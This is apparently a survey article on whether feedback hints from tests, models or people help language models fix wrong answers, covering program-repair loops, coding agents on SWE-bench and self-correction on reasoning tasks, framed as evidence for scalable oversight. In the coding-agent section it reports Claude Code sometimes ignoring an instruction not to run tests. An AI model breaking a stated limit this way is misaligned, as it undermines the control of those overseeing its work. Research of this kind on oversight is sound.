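# Whether a supervisor's hints help a language model correct its mistakes

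## What a hint is and what a fair test compares

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer written requests. People who notice a mistake in an answer often point out the problem in the same conversation and ask the model to try again. Coding tools automate this process by running the model's code against a set of tests and sending back the failures. The solver is the language model that produces and revises the answer. The supervisor is the person, test program or other model that gives feedback on it. A hint is feedback that gives some information about the error in a particular answer, but not the full solution.

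Solvers usually get more answers right after feedback than before it, but they also correct some mistakes when they answer the same question again without feedback. A fair test therefore compares second attempts made with a hint to second attempts made without one.

### One exchange

*An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT* (Sobania, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) records in full a short exchange in which an early version of OpenAI's ChatGPT received a hint. The researchers showed it a faulty function for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asked whether the function had a bug. The function was supposed to call itself with ever smaller numbers until one of them reached zero, but because of a misplaced argument, it kept calling itself with 4 and 5 when given those inputs. ChatGPT answered that the function appeared correct. The researchers replied that it was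 not, and that the inputs 4 and 5 produced an error message about too many nested calls. ChatGPT then traced the call, found the loop and reordered the arguments, which fixed the function.

That hint gave an input and a symptom. Other hints for the same function could have told the solver less, or something different:

| What the hint conveys | Example for the faulty function |
|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | "This function is wrong." |
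| Where the error is | "The mistake is in the last line." |
| Why it is an error | "The second number never changes, so the function never stops." |
| What output was expected | "For 4 and 5 it should return 1." |

Experiments have used hints similar to all four kinds. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the barest feedback is "The answer is wrong!". *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) showed location alone by putting markers around suspect passages in a solution. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) gives an example of a reason. A user wanted a rule that a projector blind stays closed for five minutes, but the solver wrote a formula that only required it to be closed at some moment in that time. The user replied that being closed at one instant is not enough. For expected output, *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues,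 2026) showed the solver up to two failed tests, each with the function call, the right result and the actual result.

More detailed hints tend to help more. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), hints that only located the faulty step led to a right answer in 39.2% of 372 wrong cases, compared with 48.7% for fuller feedback. Types of hint can't be strictly ranked, though, because a test program can give the expected output without showing where the fault lies, and a reader can spot a bad step without knowing the final answer.

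What the supervisor knows also matters. An informed supervisor has the correct answer or the hidden test results when writing the hint. Jiang and colleagues gave their feedback writer the correct answer, then masked it wherever it appeared in the feedback. They did not mask intermediate steps, so such hints can reveal much of the solution.

### Why hints interest people who study oversight

The usual ways of training a model to behave well rely on people who can judge its output, so they work less well once the answers, proofs or programs become too hard for those people to check. Scalable oversight means methods by which people or weaker models can supervise AI on tasks they cannot fully do or check themselves. The term has been used for two slightly different concerns, scarce human attention and limited human ability. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI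 Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), by Bowman and colleagues, addresses systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits* reports no known documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

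Hint-giving is a candidate method because it may require less skill from the supervisor than the alternatives. A weak supervisor is worse at the task than the solver and does not have the correct answer, so it cannot write a reliable solution for the solver to copy, and its grades for whole answers will often be wrong. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that it may still give a useful hint, such as pointing out a missing condition or a boundary case to check. The hint does not have to cover every error, but it must not mislead the solver, which supplies the knowledge the supervisor lacks.

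This reflects an asymmetry that is easy to see in programming, where one failing input is enough to prove a program wrong, but proving it right takes more than a single passing input. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) states the general hypothesis that finding the flaw in a false statement may often take less skill than confirming a true one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) starts from the related principle that verification is easier than generation, and extends it to the criticism of criticisms.

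The hypothesis concerns answers that are wrong, but a weak supervisor does not know beforehand which ones those are. A critic looking for a flaw in a correct answer may invent one, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that model-written critiques sometimes contain invented problems.

That last work is about judging, which is a different job from correcting. A judge gives a verdict, such as a score or a preference between two answers, and a language model in this role is called an LLM judge. If developers then train a model on those verdicts, the model also learns the judge's mistakes. Correction is meant to produce a better answer, and even a vague remark can be enough for that if the solver knows the subject. A supervisor could plausibly judge poorly and still give useful hints, so evidence about one job does not settle the other.

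### Three things inside one gain

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right, receives feedback on the other 40, and then gets 16 of those right. Its accuracy has risen from 60% to 76%. The solver learned that its answers were wrong, got another attempt, and read a hint about each error. Any of these could have produced some of the 16 correct answers, so the hints may not account for the whole gain.

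Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated them using small code-writing models. When a program failed, the solver got up to eight retries. In one condition it simply received the original request again. In another it saw its failed program and a bare notice that the program was incorrect, which works like a placebo in a drug trial. A further condition added the real test output. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, the shares of tasks solved were:

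| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% |
| Original request again | 74.9% |
| Failed program and bare notice | 68.8% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% |

The test output seems to add 12.2 points compared with no retry, but it lowers the score by 6.1 points compared with a plain repeat of the request. Verma attributes this to anchoring, in which a solver that sees its failed program tends to write nearly the same program again. The penalty shrank as the models improved, and at 7 billion parameters the conditions scored about the same.

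*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reports a similar experiment, also with very small models, in which the hint's content did help. Facts from running the program helped more than generic text of the same shape. But giving the solver its failed program plus those facts worked no better than fresh attempts, with 26 successes each out of 290 hard cases. The facts seem to have offset the harm done by showing the solver its own bad code.

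Telling a stronger solver only that its answer is wrong can help it considerably. When Yen and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, only that its code had failed, its success rate within five attempts was 17 to 26 points higher than with five independent attempts. They attribute the difference to the model's ability to work out the cause by itself. The same message changed the success rates of two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, by at most 3.3 points. Because the relative sizes of the three parts of the gain vary, an experiment has to measure them for the solver and task at hand.

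### Repair rate, retry baseline and pass@k

Two conditional probabilities make the comparison exact. Both concern only the questions that the solver got wrong the first time:

repair rate = P(next answer right | first answer wrong, hint given)

retry baseline = P(next answer right | first answer wrong, no hint given)

The hint's contribution is the repair rate minus the retry baseline. In the invented example, the repair rate is 16 out of 40, or 40%. If the model would have corrected 10 of the 40 on a second attempt without a hint, the retry baseline is 25% and the hint adds 15 points to the repair rate. Of the 16-point rise in overall accuracy, the extra attempt accounts for 10 points and the hint for 6.

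One cannot read the retry baseline off the solver's ordinary accuracy, because the questions it got wrong are on average the harder ones. Let q be the chance that a single attempt solves a given question, and let q have mean μ and variance σ² across questions. If attempts are independent, then

retry baseline = E[q(1 − q)] / E[1 − q] = μ − σ²/(1 − μ).

A solver with 60% accuracy has a 60% retry baseline only if all questions are equally hard for it. If it always solves 60 of 100 questions and never solves the other 40, the baseline is zero. A high repair rate on easy questions therefore proves little, because fresh attempts would often succeed too. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* that repairs and fresh attempts both succeed more often as tasks get easier. They also used equal budgets, so a method that generates twenty programs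 during repair is compared with twenty fresh ones.

In the retry without a hint, the solver can either start afresh or revise its first answer with no new information. *DeFAb* (2026) has both arms revise an initial proposal once but gives only one arm the checker's account of what went wrong, which isolates the effect of the feedback. Comparing against a fresh start answers the more practical question of whether the whole procedure beats simply trying again. Verma's results show that the two baselines can differ by several points.

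Multiple-choice questions need another reference point, because telling a solver that its answer is wrong eliminates an option. With four choices, a solver that guesses among the remaining three will be right a third of the time. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told five models from 2024 and early 2025 which of their answers were incorrect. DeepSeek-R1 then corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, while GPT-4o matched the guessing rate. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected about 17%, well below the guessing rate.

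Researchers who allow a model many attempts often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For independent attempts at a single question, it equals 1 − (1 − q)^k, where q is the chance that any one attempt is right, so a 20% chance per attempt becomes 67% over five. The measure assumes that something can pick out the right attempt. In programming, a test suite does this, but someone with five conflicting diagnoses gains little from one of them being correct if they can't tell which. The measure that *Seq@K* is named after is the chance of success within K attempts, with feedback after each failure. It makes the same assumption, because the exchange stops as soon as a checker accepts an answer.

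### What the method depends on

A hint can lead to a better answer that people can rely on only if the supervisor can find an error, the solver uses the hint, and someone can tell whether the revision is right.

Yen and colleagues show how much the value of a critique can depend on what the supervisor knows. They used questions from specialist domains, each with a list of requirements for grading the answer, and measured the share of initially missed requirements that the solver later met. Across five models, the share was 36.5% with independent retries and 34.4% when the solver learned only that it had failed. With critiques from a model that had not seen the list, it was 36.8%, no real improvement on retrying. With critiques from a model that had seen the list, it was 73.8%. That critic was an informed supervisor and passed on some of what the grader was looking for, so the last figure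 doesn't show what a supervisor who hasn't seen the list could achieve.

Solvers also vary in what they do with good feedback. In the same work, an AI annotator judged that 44% of 842 revisions addressed all of the feedback and 22% addressed none of it. In the coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash returned its program unchanged in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

Most experiments meet the remaining condition by using tasks where a program or a known answer settles whether the output is right. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) acknowledges that a reliable right-or-wrong signal is often unrealistic in practice, and an LLM judge is an uncertain substitute. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had a model, Gemini 3 Flash, revise them with and without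 feedback. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the fixed version just 54.6% of the time. With feedback from real conversations, it did so only 34% of the time, although there the researchers' own test of whether a problem had been fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators.

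## Program repair with hints from tests, models and programmers

Researchers can easily get hints for programming tasks, because a failing test shows an input on which the program goes wrong, and the same test can check the next attempt. Much of the early evidence on hints therefore comes from automated program repair, the study of how to fix bugs without a programmer.

### One follow-up message to ChatGPT

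The dialogue about the greatest common divisor comes from an experiment on QuixBugs, a collection of 40 short programs with a bug in each. Sobania and colleagues removed the comments, some of which gave away the solution, and asked ChatGPT, "Does this program have a bug? How to fix it?" They did this in four separate conversations per program, using versions of ChatGPT from December 2022 and January 2023. ChatGPT fixed 19 of the 40 programs at least once, but only two of them all four times. In total, 32 of the 160 attempts succeeded.

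The researchers then opened a new conversation for each of the 21 remaining programs. If the first answer was wrong again, they sent one follow-up in a fixed wording. It stated that the function did not work and gave a failing input, with either the output it should return or the error message it produced. The paper reports that hints raised the total to 31 of 40, which breaks down like this:

| Stage | Programs tried | Programs fixed |
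|---|---|---|
| Four separate attempts, no hint | 40 | 19 |
| A fifth attempt, no hint | 21 | 3 |
| One hint after the fifth attempt failed | 18 | 9 |

Three of the twelve additional fixes came before anyone gave a hint. After a hint, ChatGPT fixed 9 of the remaining 18 programs (50%). The closest thing to a retry baseline is the fifth attempt, which fixed 3 of 21 (14%). If anything, this comparison understates the hint's advantage, because ChatGPT had already failed five times on the 18 programs that got a hint, so they were probably the hardest ones.

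It is still not a controlled comparison. Nobody sent a second message without a hint, such as "The function does not work", so the effect of the failing test can't be separated from the effect of reporting the failure. There were also so few programs that the 95% confidence intervals run from about 29% to 71% for the hinted rate and from about 5% to 35% for the other.

The researchers also graded the answers by hand. They counted a fix only if ChatGPT found and corrected the planted bug, so a complete rewrite that happened to work did not count. A hint that directs the model to the planted bug can therefore raise the score even if the model produces no more working programs than it did without the hint.

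Another difficulty is that the opening question left out the program's purpose, and ChatGPT's most common reply was a request for more information. A follow-up with an expected output therefore both points out an error and supplies part of the missing specification.

For example, one longer, freer dialogue concerned bitcount, a function that should count the ones in a number's binary form but loops forever because of one wrong operator. ChatGPT asked what the function was meant to do. The researchers told it, and it replied that the code appeared to do exactly that. They then mentioned that the input 1 seemed to cause an infinite loop. ChatGPT agreed and offered four new versions. Two still looped and two were working rewrites, but none simply corrected the operator.

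### Loops that send back failing tests

The person in that experiment only copied test results into a chat window, which a script can do. Xia and Zhang (2023) automated the exchange in *Conversational Automated Program Repair*, in the same month that Sobania and colleagues finished their study. Xia and Zhang's script asks a model to fix the code and then runs the tests. If the fix fails, the script adds it and one failing test to the conversation and asks again.

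One of their examples is a function that should list the primes up to a limit. It uses "any" where it needs "all", and for the limit 2 it returns an empty list. The model's first repair negated the condition, which fixed that case but returned 2 and 4 for the limit 4. The script sent back this result along with the correct one, 2 and 3. The second repair changed "any" to "all" but also made the loop stop one number too early. After another failing test, the third repair passed.

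Xia and Zhang allowed 50 samples per bug both with and without the conversation, which makes this one of the earlier comparisons at an equal budget. They also tried a version of the conversation that only told the model its fix was still not correct. These are the numbers of Python programs, out of 30 from QuixBugs, for which each model found a version that passed the tests:

| Model | Fresh samples | "Not correct" only | With a failing test |
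|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 23 | 20 | 26 |
| CodeGen, 6 billion | 24 | 24 | 28 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 29 | 27 | 30 |
| Codex, 12 billion | 30 | 29 | 30 |

The bare notice never beat fresh sampling and usually did slightly worse, as in Verma's experiment. Adding the failing test raised results above fresh sampling, which it did not do for Verma's models. The gaps are only a few programs each, and the models date from 2022, so the disagreement may not mean much. It may have arisen because Xia and Zhang restarted the conversation after three turns. When they let conversations run longer, results peaked at three or four turns and then declined, especially for the smaller models. This fits with models anchoring on the bad code that accumulates in the conversation.

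In *Keep the Conversation Going* (2023), Xia and Zhang extended the method to larger software in a tool called ChatRepair. They tested it on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, using a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. ChatRepair first gives the model the faulty function, the location of the bug, and the failing test's name, error message and failing line. If a patch still fails the original test, ChatRepair reports only that to the model. If the patch fails a different test, it sends that test's details. After three exchanges it starts over, for up to 200 attempts per bug in the settings that replace a line or a block of code. Once a patch passes, it prompts the model for alternatives in case the first is wrong.

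ChatRepair correctly fixed 162 of 337 bugs, at an average cost of $0.42. The same model fixed 105 when it was sampled repeatedly without test information or conversation. Several differences between the two methods contributed to that gain of 57 bugs, and Xia and Zhang tested some of them separately on 80 bugs that need only a one-line change. The full method produced a passing patch for 64 of these. That number fell to 55 when the opening message left out the test information, and to 58 when the opening message included it but later feedback was reduced to a notice that the patch was wrong. A good part of the benefit therefore came from information that the model could have had before its first attempt.

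An example from Defects4J shows why. A function that reads hexadecimal numbers, which are marked with the prefix "0x", did not accept the prefix with a capital X. The failing test contained the string "0Xfade", and ChatRepair's patch added "0X" to the list of accepted prefixes. The test contained part of the answer, so the test suite acted as a kind of informed supervisor.

The conversation made no difference to the final score on QuixBugs. ChatGPT fixed all 40 Python and all 40 Java programs without any feedback when it was allowed up to 100 or 200 attempts and, in two of the three settings, was told where to edit. Sobania and colleagues therefore reported 31 fixed programs because they made few attempts, and many more retries would have fixed the rest.

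*ContrastRepair* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tries to make the hint more precise by pairing a failing test with a nearly identical one that passes. A failing test alone shows that the program mishandles an input, but not which part of the input matters. For the hexadecimal bug, "-0Xfade" fails and "-0xfade" passes, so the capital X must be the problem. With a less similar passing test, such as "0xfade", the minus sign would seem equally likely to be the cause.

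ContrastRepair therefore counts how many characters it would have to insert, delete, replace or swap to turn a passing test's input into the failing one, and picks passing tests that need few changes. If no existing test is close enough, it makes small random changes to the failing input until the function runs without crashing. This works only for bugs that cause a crash, because for other bugs it cannot check whether a new output is right.

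With up to 120 attempts per function, ContrastRepair correctly fixed 143 of the same 337 bugs. Kong and colleagues had to rebuild ChatRepair from its description, and their version fixed 124. They attribute the drop from ChatRepair's original 162 mainly to the smaller number of attempts. ContrastRepair also adds the code of related functions to the prompt, so the paired tests do not account for the whole difference of 19 bugs.

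Older bugs may also have been in the model's training data. On 163 Java bugs published after the model's training data ended, ChatGPT fixed 126 without detailed feedback, ChatRepair fixed 130 and ContrastRepair fixed 137. Feedback still helped, but the bugs were mostly simple, and repeated attempts had already fixed most of them.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes every available test, and correct if it fixes the bug. They usually judge correctness by comparing the patch by hand with the project developers' fix. For one Defects4J bug, ChatRepair's first patch checked whether a function type was a constructor. It passed all the tests, but a correct fix also had to allow for interfaces, which no test covered. ChatRepair found that fix only when it prompted for alternatives.

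Such cases are common. Kong and colleagues counted both kinds for the 255 bugs in the older part of Defects4J that a change to one function can fix:

| Method | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without detailed feedback | 67 | 37 |
| ChatRepair, rebuilt | 101 | 52 |
| ContrastRepair | 120 | 75 |

Compared with plain ChatGPT, the rebuilt ChatRepair found plausible patches for 34 more bugs but correct ones for only 15 more. A loop that runs until the tests pass will accept any patch that passes them, and some of those patches are wrong. The problem predates language models. Ten earlier repair tools that Sobania and colleagues used for comparison together fixed 16 QuixBugs programs when judged by the tests alone, but 7 when reviewers required the fix to work on other inputs as well. A faulty test is worse still, because it gives the solver a wrong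 hint and a patch that follows the hint then passes.

In the ablations above, which remove one ingredient at a time, Xia and Zhang counted plausible patches to avoid manual inspection. The counts of 64, 58 and 55 may therefore overstate how many bugs each version actually fixed.

### Comparing at equal numbers of samples

Olausson and colleagues built their experiments around the equal-budget comparison. Their procedure builds what they call a repair tree, with the task description at the root. The model first writes several drafts, and tests run on each draft return an error message or a failing example if it fails. For every failed draft, a model writes one or more explanations of what went wrong, and each explanation leads to one or more repaired programs. In the basic setup, a single model writes everything and produces each explanation together with its repair.

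With n drafts and m repairs of each, the tree contains n + nm programs. Olausson and colleagues compared the tree's success rate with pass@k for k = n + nm fresh programs. They used Code Llama with 13 billion parameters and the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and APPS, a harder set that includes interview and competition problems.

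For GPT-4 on APPS, the outcome depended on the shape of the tree:

| Drafts | Repairs of each draft | Programs in total | Success rate relative to fresh programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 22 | 0.97 |

The gains were similar in size in the other experiments. With the best settings, the relative gain over fresh sampling was up to 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and up to 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained very little on APPS overall, but up to 34% on the competition problems, where its baseline success rate was low.

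A simple model explains why many drafts with one repair each do better than a few drafts with many. For a given task, let q be the chance that a fresh program passes. Let r be the chance that one repair of a failed draft passes, which differs from draft to draft. If everything else is independent, then

P(the whole tree fails) = [(1 − q) · E[(1 − r)^m]]^n

P(all the fresh programs fail) = (1 − q)^(n + nm)

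With one repair per draft, the tree does better exactly when the average of r, the repair rate on that task, exceeds q, the retry baseline. With more repairs per draft, variation in r lowers the tree's chance of success. Suppose half of all failed drafts are beyond repair, and each repair of the others works 40% of the time. One repair on each of ten failed drafts then gives at least one success 89% of the time, while ten repairs on each of two failed drafts succeed only 75% of the time, because both drafts may be beyond repair. Olausson and colleagues give much the same explanation, that more drafts make it more likely that one of them is close to a working program.

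Counting programs leaves out the text generated for explanations, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the total amount of generated text as the budget, and the main trends held. They also simulated someone who debugs one program at a time in a chat before giving up and starting over. Repair looked somewhat less useful in that setting, which is the closest to how people use an assistant.

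Their measurements share a limitation with most of this field. The same tests supplied the error messages and decided whether a program passed, so the success rates count plausible programs, which pass the tests but may still be incorrect.

*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) makes the same equal-budget comparison for traces, which are records of the values a program computes as it runs. It also cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that repair over several turns can do worse than repeated sampling on competition problems. The model's difficulty there is understanding the problem, and an error message about one wrong output helps little with that.

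### Explanations from stronger models and from programmers

Olausson and colleagues suspected that the weak link was the explanation, since a model that has misunderstood a task may also misdiagnose its own program. To test this, they left the solver unchanged and had a stronger model write the explanations. These are the shares of repairs that passed:

| Solver and task set | Own explanation | Explanation by GPT-3.5 | Explanation by GPT-4 |
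|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama, HumanEval | 9.1% | 20.1% | 39.3% |
| Code Llama, APPS | 1.1% | 2.2% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5, APPS | 4.7% | not applicable | 11.5% |

On APPS, GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's explanations repaired its programs about as often as GPT-4 repaired its own, which was 10.8% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two models were repairing different faulty programs. At every budget, GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's explanations also outperformed fresh samples from GPT-3.5 alone. This is good evidence that the content of a hint matters, but the supervisor was the stronger model, and a developer with access to GPT-4 could also ask it to write the program.

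For GPT-4 itself they turned to people. They recruited 15 graduate students and one professional machine learning engineer, and chose 40 failing programs that GPT-4 had written for 20 APPS tasks. Two participants explained the fault in each program, which produced 80 explanations. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each one, and another 25 from each of two explanations of its own per program. The share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% with GPT-4's explanations to 52.6% with the participants':

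| Difficulty | Tasks | GPT-4's explanations | Participants' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 14 | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 3 | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3 | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 20 | 33.3% | 52.6% |

The relative improvement is largest for the competition problems, but that result depends heavily on one explanation, from which 25 of the 44 successful repairs with human help came. Explanations also varied a lot in how much they helped on the easy tasks. For one introductory program, GPT-4 succeeded in all 25 attempts with one participant's explanation and in none with the other's.

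The researchers also read all 160 explanations and found obvious errors in 32 of GPT-4's 80 and 7 of the participants' 80. One faulty program was supposed to announce the winner of an election, the candidate with more votes than any other, but it required more than half of all votes. GPT-4's explanation proposed accepting exactly half, which is still the wrong rule. Some of the participants' mistakes were also serious. One participant correctly noticed that a program started its search for a minimum from a value the rules excluded, but suggested starting from negative infinity, which no later value could replace.

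People proposed a different approach to the whole problem somewhat more often than GPT-4 did (23 cases against 18), while GPT-4 more often suggested a small edit. Seven human explanations included an expression of uncertainty, and none of GPT-4's did. Only two of the human explanations contained pseudocode or Python beyond a single expression, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a solution from them.

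Each participant saw the error message and two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, and was free to use them, so the experiment does not strictly compare people with GPT-4. A participant who could tell a good explanation from a bad one would score well even without finding any bug unaided. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation, so it compares the two kinds of hint but does not measure how much either adds to a retry. Nobody recorded how long the participants took. They were skilled programmers working mostly on introductory problems, and the solver was the GPT-4 of early 2023. On those problems the participants were often the better debuggers, so the result provides little evidence about supervisors who are weaker than the model.

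### Test output compared with written explanations

In the repair tree, the explanation always comes on top of an error message. Later researchers have compared the two directly. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, collected 3,914 faulty pieces of Python code, some with planted errors, some that a model had got wrong by itself, and some from real projects. They gave five models one attempt at a repair with each of six kinds of feedback. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the explanations, either with or without the correct solution in front of it. On average, the models repaired this much of the code:

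| Feedback | Code repaired |
|---|---|
| Informed explanation, test output, code-checker warnings and bare notice together | 63.6% |
| Explanation by a model that had seen the solution | 62.9% |
| Test output | 57.9% |
| Bare notice that the code is wrong | 53.1% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | 49.2% |
| Explanation by a model that had not seen the solution | 48.8% |

Test output added 4.8 points compared with telling the solvers only that their code was wrong, and an explanation from a small model that had seen the solution added 9.8. Once solvers had that explanation, all the other feedback together added less than a point. When the same small model wrote explanations without seeing the solution, solvers did 4.3 points worse than when they were told only that their code was wrong. When Dai and colleagues allowed several rounds, most of the improvement came in the first two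 or three.

Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this work in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, using an earlier version of the benchmark in which a model without the solution wrote all the explanations. The types of feedback ranked in nearly the same order. With GPT-4o, test output led to a repair in 60.4% of cases, the bare notice in 57.5% and the explanation in 50.2%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 66.6%, 62.5% and 56.0%.

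They also split the GPT-4o results by source. On the short exercises of HumanEval, test output was no better than the bare notice (78.7% against 79.3%), but on functions taken from larger projects it was better (42.1% against 35.7%). Plausibly, the description of a short exercise already specifies what the code should do, so a failing test adds little. Code from a larger project depends on conventions that the model may not know, so an expected output gives it new information.

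They then tested GPT-4o mini on 50 Java programs with planted logic errors. It repaired 43 with the bare notice, 41 with test output and 37 with the explanation, but no difference between any two of these was statistically significant. Lalonde and colleagues note that the Java testing tool gives terser messages than its Python counterpart. GPT-4o mini had also planted the errors itself, which may have made them easy for it to recognise. On another 50 programs that would not compile, it repaired 47 with the compiler's message and 46 with the bare notice, both significantly more than the 39 it repaired with the explanation.

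The two kinds of feedback can also reinforce each other. *ConvCodeWorld* (2025) combines compiler messages, test output and written comments at either novice or expert level. Without novice comments, six open models of up to 33 billion parameters gained almost nothing when the test output covered all the tests instead of some. With expert comments, most models improved with fuller test output. Expert comments may help the model recognize what to look for in the results.

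The amount of context given with the test output also matters. The repair tool in *CausalRepair* (2026) gives the model the parts of the test code on which the failing line depends. When its developers provided only the failing line and the error message, the number of correct fixes fell by 38.3%. Turning off the repeated rounds of repair had a smaller effect, lowering the number of correct fixes from 313 to 255. This second comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback, because it also removes the later attempts.

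### What coding agents do with test output

Today, models get most of this feedback without anyone deciding to send it. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands in a loop. It typically reads the code, makes a change, runs some tests and revises. The agent chooses the tests and sometimes writes them, so it arranges for its own hints unless a person or a smaller model is steering it.

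Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, examined 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, ranging from 2.0 for one agent using GPT-5.2 to 18.7 for another using Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, 57.9% of the runs passed, and runs near the end of a session passed more often than those at the start.

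To find out what this feedback achieves, Lin and colleagues gave three agents 200 of the bugs, once with freedom to run code and once with instructions not to run the project's tests and without the software needed to do so. Hidden tests then decided which bugs the agents had fixed. The benchmark has a "Lite" and a "Verified" version, and 100 bugs came from each:

| Agent and model | Bugs | Fixed without running tests | Fixed with tests |
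|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Verified | 13% | 14% |

Access to test output raised the two commercial agents' results by 1.25 points on average, which is not statistically significant. Across all three agents, only the attempt with tests succeeded in 29 cases, and only the attempt without them succeeded in 24. Claude Code used less than half as much text when it could not run tests, and finished in about half the time.

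Claude Code sometimes broke the ban and got a usable test result in about one of every three tasks. When the researchers blocked the commands outright on the Verified bugs, it fixed 63% instead of 67%. With 100 bugs per comparison, a real benefit of a few points could easily go unnoticed, so the experiment is stronger evidence against a large effect than a small one. The models may also have seen some of these bugs in training, although the Qwen model's training data predates the Verified set and its results there show the same pattern.

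These results seem to contradict ChatRepair, where test information and conversation raised the number of correct fixes by half. The results differ partly because the newer models need less help. Claude Code and Codex made only one edit in 54% to 66% of cases, whether or not they could run tests. When they succeeded, they nearly always found the right file without tests.

The other part is which tests the agents ran. ChatRepair's hints came from the tests that a patch had to pass, while the agents on SWE-bench never saw the hidden tests and relied on ones they picked themselves. Lin and colleagues looked at cases where an agent had checked its patch but failed to fix the bug both with and without tests. Claude Code had seen at least one of its own tests pass in 81% of its cases, and Codex in all of its cases. A model that has misunderstood a bug report can easily choose a test based on the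 same misunderstanding, and if that test passes, the model has no reason to look again.

The weaker Qwen model had a different problem. It rarely got its own tests to pass, and the output of repeated runs filled up its context window. It did best when its instructions allowed only one test run, fixing 14% of the Lite bugs and 17% of the Verified ones. It often exceeded that limit, but it submitted a patch far more often than when it had no limit.

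## Reasoning tasks where the supervisor knows the answer

A solver may fail to correct a mistake because the hint was poor or because it used a good hint poorly. In coding, for example, an agent's own test may miss the bug, or a good test may catch it but the next patch may be no better. Most experiments mix these two cases. Researchers can separate them using mathematics, science and trivia questions with known answers. A supervisor that has the answer, and often a worked solution too, should rarely give bad advice, so the errors that remain after its hints indicate how well the solver uses them.

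### Finding an error and correcting it

This design grew out of doubts about self-correction, in which a model reviews its own answer and tries to improve it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models review and revise their answers for up to two rounds. In one version, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change anything. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

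| Model and task | First answer | Revised, stopping once right | Revised twice without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without the check, the models changed many right answers because they could not distinguish them from wrong ones. The check prevented this and gave the models more tries at the questions they had missed. Extra tries can raise accuracy a lot on multiple-choice questions, even if they are guesses. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so someone who rules out the first answer and makes two different guesses among the other four will be right half the time. Guessing this way on the missed questions would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 87.9%, close to its actual 89.7%, and GPT-4's to 91.0%, well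 above its actual 85.5%.

Huang and colleagues also found a case where feedback only made up for unclear instructions. The model had to write text that included a set of given concepts, and the feedback stated requirements that the original instructions had left vague. Self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With clearer instructions from the start, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

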